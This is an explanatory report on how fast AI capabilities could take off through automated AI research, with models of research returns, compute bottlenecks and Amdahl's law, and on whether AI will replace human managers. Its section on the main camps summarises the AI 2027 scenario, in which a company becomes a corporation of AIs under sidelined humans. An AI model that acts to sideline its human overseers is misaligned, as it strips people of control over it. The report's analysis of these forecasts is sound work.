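# How fast AI could take off, and whether machines will soon run companies in place of people

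## What does the forecast say?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some forecasters expect it to last only months or a few years. Some of them also expect the resulting machines to out-think human managers, and company owners to put the machines in charge. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it seems less remote now that AI does much of the work of building AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

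### How long a takeoff lasts, and when it starts

Takeoff speed means how long the takeoff lasts. A timeline is a forecast of the date by which AI reaches a given level of ability. People often confuse the two, but one can be short while the other is long. One forecaster might expect human-level AI next year and nothing far beyond it until 2060. Another might expect human-level AI only in 2050, but AI far beyond that level a few weeks later.

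The last stage of a takeoff is superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines "much better" as a lead over the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. On a scale where the median programmer scores 0 and the best programmer scores 1, a superintelligent one would score 3. Nobody has such a scale, so the number mainly shows how large a gap the forecasters have in mind.

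The start of the takeoff is also hard to define. Many writers call it AGI, artificial general intelligence, but mean different things by the term. According to *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version in mind. Counting from a milder version makes the takeoff look longer. The essay also argues that the main dispute has changed. A decade ago, people disagreed about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even many people who are relaxed about AI expect it soon, and they disagree with worried people about how much will happen afterwards.

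Researchers define "fast" and "slow" takeoff in different ways, which can mislead readers. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. The forecast discussed here is moderate on that scale. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an economic upheaval. Rich economies grow at about 2% a year, which doubles output in 35 years.

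In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the report. Davidson's milestones require AI that is good enough to do these tasks and enough computing power to run it in place of every person doing them, but they don't require any employer to have made the switch.

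### A fast rise and a sudden jump

Speed is also different from suddenness. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, defines continuity by how surprising progress is. Progress is continuous if it follows a trend that people could have extended in advance, and discontinuous if it breaks from that trend. Fast and slow takeoffs can each be continuous or discontinuous.

Chan and colleagues work through a case in which AI does all of the research that improves AI. They start from an estimate that software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power yields, now doubles about every 4.5 months. In their example, each doubling enlarges the automated workforce, so the next one takes only about 76% as long (3.4 months, then 2.6, then 2.0). The ninth doubling takes about two weeks. By then about 17 months have passed, the software is 512 times as efficient,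 and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Despite this speed, a plot of the progress would be a smooth curve with no sudden jump. The example makes the large assumptions that research will stay as productive as past data suggest and that shortages of computing power and data will not slow it.

An earlier post from Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, explains where such a speed-up could come from. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model as good as its own researchers can run a great many copies on the same chips. In the post's scenario, a research staff grows from hundreds of people to the equivalent of tens of millions. The post was responding to the hope that AI would stay manageable because each model had been only somewhat better than the last. That record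 is decent evidence against a sudden jump but much weaker evidence about speed, because it dates from before AI could match expert researchers. The post predicted that less capable AI would bring some speed-up before that point, and that AI at that level would bring a far larger one. As Astral Codex Ten points out, progress can be continuous and still be dangerously fast.

### Good's argument

The reasoning behind a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

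The explosion requires the process to repeat, with one AI building a better one, which then builds a better one again. Good left this step implicit, and Toby Ord (2026) makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good's premises support the first round, but they do not settle how large each later improvement will be or how long it will take. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines could keep redesigning themselves forever and the total gain would never exceed twice the first. Ord therefore includes in self-improvement the cases where the gains soon fade or only speed up progress by a fixed factor. Outcomes also vary in simulations by the AI Futures Project, where some runs end in a takeoff lasting a few months and in others the explosion fades until developers obtain more computing power.

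Present-day versions of the argument start from a less capable machine than Good's, one that needs to surpass people only at AI research. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on the kind that software alone could cause with no growth in the stock of chips, usually called a software intelligence explosion. Developers can use a better AI program to work on the next one almost at once, whereas better chips take years of construction and manufacturing. The weaker starting point makes an explosion easier to begin, but it also means that the resulting machines might be brilliant at AI research and mediocre at other things, including running a company.

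### Three claims in one

The forecast that machines will soon run companies in place of people consists of three separate claims:

1. AI progress will accelerate sharply.
2. AI will then manage companies better than people do.
3. Owners will therefore replace human managers, and quickly.

AI progress could accelerate without producing AIs that are good at managing companies, because AI research is unusually well suited to automation. Chan and colleagues point out that the work is mostly digital, that it has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. An AI can change a training program and quickly find out whether the change helped. But it may take five years to see whether building a second factory was a good decision, and even then people will disagree about why. Chan and colleagues add that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such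 as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so in general.

Even if AI became the better manager, owners might not give it the job. They would have to notice that it was better, which is hard when results depend on luck and the state of the market. They would also have to trust it and find someone to answer for its mistakes. The people best placed to recommend the change are often the managers who would lose their jobs. Official projections show no sign of a rapid handover. *Top Executives*, a page the US Bureau of Labor Statistics updated in October 2026, projects that the number of top executives will grow by 5% between 2025 and 2035, against 3% for all occupations. Because this is a projection of demand for managers and not a finding about what AI can do, it is weak evidence against the claim that AI will manage better, and only slightly stronger evidence against the claim that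 owners will then put AI in charge.

The later claims could also come true without the earlier ones. Steady progress, with no takeoff, might eventually yield an AI that manages better than people. Owners might even hand over to an AI that manages somewhat *worse* if it is cheap enough, given that the median American general or operations manager earned $105,770 in 2025. So each claim needs its own evidence. The whole forecast is right only if all three claims are true, so someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the forecast only about 34%.

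### Who runs a company now

In this report, management means setting a company's goals, dividing its money and people among tasks, supervising the work and answering for the result. No single person does all of this in a large company.

A company's owners, its shareholders, do little to run it. They help elect the board of directors, and some major transactions need their consent, but they have no right to run daily operations, according to the law textbook Open Casebook. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the *General Corporation Law* places a company's affairs "under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

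The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the senior executives. It relies on those executives for most of what it knows, but *The Delaware Way*, an official guide to the law from the State of Delaware, warns that directors must critically examine what management gives them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a similar job in its principles for boards across many legal systems: guiding strategy and budgets, overseeing large investments and acquisitions, and choosing, monitoring and if necessary replacing the chief executive.

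The chief executive turns the strategy into policies and budgets, directs the other executives and reports to the board. The middle managers below them run departments, branches and shifts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classes general and operations managers as "top executives", but much of the work it lists for them is middle management: making staff schedules, assigning work and seeing that projects get finished. It counts about 3.6 million of them in the United States and 291,600 chief executives, a ratio of roughly twelve to one, so most of the jobs at stake rank below chief executive.

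In a small firm, one person may be the owner, chief executive and manager. The owner of an independent shop may personally hire, train and supervise staff and check quality, and 27% of American chief executives are self-employed. Such an owner could hand the daily decisions to an AI without asking anyone. Shareholders in a listed company cannot do that directly, and a board would have to act for them.

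"Replacing the managers" here means that AI takes over the day-to-day decisions of the chief executive and the managers below, while the owners and directors stay in place. A company where this has happened is an AI-run company, whether or not people still do other work in it. AI could also have several lesser degrees of control, or one greater, and a chain of grocery shops can illustrate them all.

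| Degree of control | What the AI does in the chain | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Forecasts milk sales and suggests an order | Whether to follow the suggestion |
| AI makes routine decisions | Places the milk order itself | The spending limits and the exceptions |
| AI manages people | Writes the rota, assigns tasks and rates the staff | The goals, the budget and usually dismissals |
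| AI-run company | Sets prices and budgets, and opens and closes shops | Who sits on the board, and whether to keep the AI |
| Fully automated firm | Does all of that, and the buying, accounting and shelf-stacking too | At most, what owners and directors decide |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described a firm of the last kind, in which AI is the workforce as well as the management. The boundaries in the table are less clear in practice. A shop manager who approves every order the software suggests, without looking, has in effect let the software decide. A company that reports "using AI in management" could be in any row of the table, though the top row is the easiest to reach.

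### The main camps

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the view that both takeoff and replacement will be fast. In its scenario, AI goes from superhuman programmer to superintelligence within months, while the fictional company that built it becomes a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of sidelined humans. That company is an AI laboratory, which is about the easiest kind of business for AI to take over.

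Others expect gradual change throughout. Planned Obsolescence describes people who think AI will help rich economies keep growing at 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps add half a percentage point. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes a very different kind of gradual change, a "slow" takeoff that is a continuous acceleration spread widely across the world rather than a breakthrough within a small group. Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that these versions would already transform the economy.

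Some people between these camps expect rapid progress inside AI laboratories but slow change everywhere else, because experiments, supply chains, regulation and organisational habits do not speed up along with the software. For a while, this would be hard to distinguish from a fast takeoff, because even a fast takeoff might not change much outside the laboratories at first. Planned Obsolescence describes the classic fast view as one in which physical technology hardly improves during the months when AI software is advancing explosively, and people outside the AI companies see little of that progress until afterwards.

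## Why might AI progress speed up sharply?

Most people who expect a fast takeoff expect it because of a feedback loop. AI companies employ researchers to make AI better, and better AI can do more of that research. Suppose a company has many copies of an expert-level model working on the next one. The copies find a better training method, cleaner data, or a way to get the same answers from fewer calculations. The company then runs the improved model on the same chips, and it does more research than the old one did. The next improvement might come sooner, or it might come later because the easy improvements have already been found. Whether progress speeds up sharply depends on which effect is stronger.

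### Millions of researchers on the same chips

The loop would start with a very large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

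This assumes that an AI of expert ability will need no more computing power to run than today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what happens if the first such AI needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the computing required to fall soon afterwards, since the copies would be working on reducing it, among other things.

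Automating AI research could make progress keep accelerating, because an automated workforce grows as a result of its own work. A large workforce alone would not be enough. A company that went from a thousand researchers to a million would get a one-off jump in speed, and might then slow down as it used up its best ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, even at the present pace of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

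AI progress would speed up somewhat even before full automation. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could spend all their time on the other 5%, giving those tasks twenty times as much attention as before. But human hours would still be fixed, so the feedback loop would be weaker until AI could do the last tasks too.

### Why software is faster than hardware

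Ord describes a version of this loop for chips, proposed in 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles in two years, and that the researchers who achieve this are computer programs. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. By the end of the fourth year, computing speed would be infinite. But a new kind of chip may need a new factory, and builders can't finish it in half the time just because the chip's designers think twice as fast.

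Improving software avoids most of the delay of building a factory, because a company can copy an improved model onto chips it already owns. Training and testing still take time, but much less.

Hardware research has probably had better returns than software research. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They think these figures may be somewhat too high, but most estimates for software are well below them. The case for a software explosion therefore depends on how quickly developers can put each improvement to use.

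### Fizzle or explosion

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two possible outcomes with an imaginary AI that writes research papers. It writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two AIs need three months to write. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four AIs need four and a half months to write. The work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress keeps slowing.

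Now suppose the work needed for each doubling grows by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and then about 1.1 months. If the pattern continued, progress would become infinite after eight months.

Growth is steady and exponential when each doubling of software efficiency takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. This is the dividing line between the fizzle above and the explosion. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The value of r is about 0.63 in the fizzle, 1 on the dividing line and about 1.7 in the explosion.

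An r below 1 rules out a runaway process, but progress could still be fast for the first year. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### The standard model

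Most mathematical models of the loop borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) represents duplicated effort. If it were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. At 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. At 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve by about a quarter.

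While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, the amount of labour is the company's computing power, C, multiplied by how much work each unit of computing power yields, so L = C · A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the growth rate rises if λ > β, or equivalently, if λ/β > 1.

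The ratio λ/β equals r. When a human staff grows at a steady percentage each year, extra researchers raise the growth rate of A, while ideas becoming harder to find lowers it. The two effects balance when A grows λ/β times as fast as the staff. Each doubling of research then comes with λ/β doublings of efficiency, which is how r was defined.

Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β. The two quantities are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values can differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 in this report and 1.2 in Ord.

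### Why r does not settle the speed

Write k for λ−β, g for the growth rate at the moment of full automation, and G for the growth rate t years later. Because G is proportional to A^k, it grows at k times the rate at which A grows, so dG/dt = k · G². The solution is:

1/G = 1/g − k · t

Setting G to 10g shows that progress becomes ten times as fast after 0.9/(k · g) years.

These examples assume a starting rate of g = 1.1 a year, which means that efficiency triples annually. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use this estimate for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Even when r is 1.5, the wait for the tenfold pace depends on λ and β. It is 4.1 years with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, 2.7 years with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, and 16 years with λ = 0.15 and β = 0.1.

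The value of r shows whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β and on how fast progress was at the start. We can therefore infer very little from r alone about how long a takeoff would last.

Under the same formula, efficiency becomes infinite after 1/(k · g) years, or 4.5 years in the first case. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Any given stock of chips can do only so much, and r must fall below 1 as software approaches that limit. The equation could still describe most of the rise if the limit is far enough above the starting point. Similarly, exponential growth is a useful model of the start of an epidemic, even though the epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect.

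A more awkward problem is that an increase in A, or efficiency, means more copies of the same AI in the derivation above, so Ord describes the result as a "labour explosion" and not strictly an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. Ord still regards the derivation as giving something of a lower bound, because the AIs could work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful than making more copies. That seems right, as long as the first fully automated researchers are good enough for extra copies to be useful.

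### How large is r?

In principle, estimating r only requires dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson make a rough estimate for computer algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise taking that result with "an especially large grain of salt".

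Ho and Whitfill estimate r more carefully for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error). They measure research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and combine the counts with existing estimates of how fast efficiency has improved. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% range, 1.07 to 3.2, is the only one entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two areas both include 1, and one of them runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

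These figures are less reliable than they look. Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of improvement for each area, so they have to assume that progress was steady. Counting papers in one area also misses ideas that came from another. For instance, language models rely on "residual connections", a design that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some of the apparent gains from research may have come from larger machines, in which case r would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing.

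Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power instead of papers. Staff grew at a rate of about 0.85 a year and computing power at about 1.3. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the research input, r is about 0.96, which is lower than the central estimates from papers and just below 1, the threshold for an explosion. This estimate also counts growth in computing power as part of the research input, and Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding computing power fixed could push all their estimates below 1.

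The Forethought papers give higher estimates of r because they count more kinds of improvement. Eth and Davidson start from an earlier Epoch estimate for image recognition, 1.4 with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and reach a best guess of 1 to 4 before allowing for fixed computing power. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the same 1.4 and adjusts it in several steps.

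| Consideration | Estimate of r after including it |
|---|---|
| Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better use of tools | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware to provide easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

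The estimate ends close to where it began, after reaching 4 along the way. The adjustments are large and rest partly on guesswork. The first one doubles the estimate, and without it the same steps would end at about 0.6, which would mean that progress fizzles out. Davidson and Houlden recognise this uncertainty and use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. That seems fair, since the data make an explosion plausible but are nowhere near good enough to show that one would happen.

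### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

For their example, Chan and colleagues put Ho and Whitfill's numbers into the standard model. Averaged across the three areas, those numbers give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes only about 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

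The estimate of 1.40 for λ is the weakest number here. λ is meant to capture duplicated effort, but a value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right, even though the data cannot determine either number well. In that case r may still be usable, but Chan and colleagues' date depends on the difference between λ and β, which shrinks if both numbers shrink in proportion.

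With the same inputs, the formula above gives 15 months, slightly less than their 17 because it lets progress accelerate during each doubling and stops at exactly ten times the initial pace. If r and the starting pace stay the same, the time rises to 21 months when λ is 1 and almost three years when λ is 0.6. If the starting rate is also the slower 1.1 a year, it takes nearly five years. All of these are remarkably fast by normal standards, but the "year and a half" is at the fast end of the range.

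However, the calculation is cautious in assuming that progress would start at today's pace even after millions of AIs took over all the research. If full automation immediately doubled the pace, every later step would take half as long.

Besides steady returns and ample computing power and data, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A. This is reasonable if A measures how cheaply an AI runs, because halving the cost lets developers run twice as many copies for the same money. But the estimates of r come from data on how cheaply developers can *train* an AI, and cheaper training mainly lets them build a more capable one. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is equivalent to. It could be more than the model assumes, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

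### How big and how quick

Davidson and Houlden ask how much progress an intelligence explosion would produce before it ended. They imagine an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while its computing power stays fixed. They then run many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

One of these is the initial jump in speed. When five AI researchers were asked about it directly, their answers implied that software progress would become about 10 times as fast. When they considered the sources of the speed-up one at a time, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic calculation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AIs would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

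Another uncertainty is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^24 calculations in 30 years of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10^28, so software could become 10,000 times as efficient just by learning as well as people do. Even people are probably not the best possible learners, since they don't always study and they spend much of the day on things unrelated to their jobs. Taking this into account, Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten away, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, but they call this figure a massive remaining uncertainty.

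The simulations give the following chances:

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress led from GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, to the first ChatGPT. Another three led to o3, which could reason through difficult problems in mathematics and programming. The explosion would add a similar amount of progress to systems that already matched human researchers. *AI 2027* describes a faster explosion. By Davidson and Houlden's rough comparison, their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind that scenario.

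Davidson and Houlden's result looks similar to Chan and colleagues', but nearly all of its speed comes from an initial jump at full automation. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes about 11 days, and the next takes only about 3% less time. Chan and colleagues' calculation has no initial jump, and each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before. Someone who doubts that the loop can sustain itself should therefore find Chan and colleagues' calculation much less convincing, but could still accept much of Davidson and Houlden's.

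Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in its exact numbers. They do argue that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it is now and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major new approach to AI.

All these calculations leave out chips and the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes them. In its model, progress in one area of research helps the others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this, provided that AI takes them over quickly enough, which is a big assumption.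 Still, the result means that a software feedback loop too weak to cause explosive growth on its own might do so when combined with better chips and more money.

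## What could keep the speed-up small or slow?

Most of these calculations assume that AI progress depends only on research effort. But an automated laboratory would also need chips to test ideas, time to train each new model, data to train it on, and perhaps people for some of the work. A shortage of any of these could delay everything else. Developers or governments could also deliberately slow the process.

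### Chips for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, distinguishes three uses of computing power: running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model. A company could have plenty of computing power for one use and too little for another.

Suppose a company goes from 2,000 human researchers to the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, but has no more chips for experiments than before. Each researcher then gets one ten-thousandth as much computing power. This matters less if more thinking can replace experiments, for example by improving the design of tests and ruling out bad ideas earlier. If it can't, most of the 20 million will be waiting for results.

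Epoch AI, as quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, pointed out that in other parts of the economy one input often can't easily replace another, but knew of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to produce one. They combine experiments and researchers using a standard formula from economics:

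F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the two inputs have equal weight and labour grows a hundredfold while K stays fixed, research effort grows about thirtyfold when σ is 2 but does not quite double when σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double it.

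The value of σ therefore changes what a software intelligence explosion requires:

| Value of σ | Condition for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1, as in the standard model |
| Exactly 1 | r is above 1/(1−γ) |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

In the middle row, r describes what happens when labour and computing power grow together. In an online discussion, Whitfill cites a news report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. Those figures imply a γ of about 0.59, so r would have to be above 2.4, and the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill would all be too low. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the bottom row fairly implausible because it would let even a fixed number of human researchers cause an explosion.

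However, the table is about acceleration that continues indefinitely, and a σ slightly below 1 would still allow a very large speed-up. With equal weights, unlimited labour could raise research effort up to 16-fold if σ is 0.8, and up to 512-fold if σ is 0.9.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If computing can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee, and they did. For every 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages, computing per employee rose by about 2.6%, which gives a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

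Their second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, on the reasoning that as the best models get larger, so do the experiments needed to improve them. Training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on experiments, much as a commuter who has to drive spends more on petrol when the price rises. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

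Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing for most of the period, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. When they calculate computing prices differently, the first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

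The disagreement depends on whether researchers have to test their ideas at nearly full size. More efficient algorithms don't remove that need, because they increase what the same computing power can do equally for training and for experiments. Better ways of predicting large-scale results from small tests would help. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and that more research might improve them. But small tests can mislead. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in little ones, so a laboratory that ran only small experiments might have underrated it.

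Whitfill suggests that σ might start above 1 and fall below it during a takeoff, in which case progress would accelerate for a while and then fizzle.

### Work that AI cannot do yet

Suppose a research project has ten steps, each of which takes a week and can't begin until the previous one is finished. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project will still take a week for the remaining step. Automating 90% of the work makes the project ten times as fast, but a smarter AI could not speed it up further without taking over the tenth step.

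*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), a blog post about scientific progress, gives the general formula, which comes from computer design and is known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and S is how many times as fast it makes that share. When f is 90% and S is 10, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. Raising S to 100 makes the project 9.2 times as fast, and even an infinite S makes it only 10 times as fast. Improving an AI at the tasks it already does therefore soon adds very little to the project's speed.

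Automating 99% of the tasks raises the maximum speed-up to a hundredfold, so going from 90% to 99% multiplies the maximum speed by ten, just as going from nothing to 90% did. A laboratory might therefore speed up only modestly while it automates most of its work, then much more as AI takes over the last few tasks. People could also move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, but this helps only if adding people gets those tasks done sooner.

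*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of AI research. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of an AI, but the copies all fail at the same tasks. More capable software shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the model, each 1% improvement in technology shrinks that share by μ (mu) percent. If μ were 0.5, a hundredfold improvement would cut the share to a tenth, which under Amdahl's law would raise the maximum speed-up tenfold. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it covers only one of the limits on the speed-up.

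Davidson and colleagues find that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes them over fast enough. For example, if the share of work left to people halves every year, the maximum speed-up doubles every year, but if the share gets stuck at 5%, the speed-up can never exceed twentyfold.

Chan and colleagues say that Davidson and colleagues' result depends on fast automation of both software and hardware research. It therefore gives less support to an explosion from software alone. They also say that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress. So the result shows that an explosion could happen despite such tasks, but someone who expects the last ones to take decades to automate has no reason to change their mind.

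### How short one round of improvement can get

In practice, AI progress comes in rounds, although the standard equation treats it as continuous. An AI helps to build a better AI, which has to be finished before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that it determines whether progress could ever become infinite.

Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of the rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ for the gains they produce. On a graph, A has a vertical asymptote (it goes to infinity by a particular date) only if both of these are true:

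- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Even enormous gains per round can't make an AI's ability infinite by any date if the rounds stay too long. Suppose each round takes six months and squares the AI's ability, which starts at 2 on some scale. Over two years it goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability remains finite because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period.

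Even if each round is shorter than the last, there may be no asymptote. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, thirty rounds take four years and nearly 1,700 take eight. The total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many rounds would be finished.

Solomonoff's example does meet the condition. Its doublings of computing speed take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on, and an infinite number of them fit into four years. But this requires later doublings to take less than a day, then less than a second. The outcome is very different if there is a minimum time for each doubling:

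| Minimum time per doubling | Computing speed after four years | Growth in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times the start | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 32 times the start | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 64 times the start | 4,096-fold |
| None | Infinite | |

With any minimum at all, the infinity disappears and growth settles into a steady exponential. But that exponential could still be astonishingly fast.

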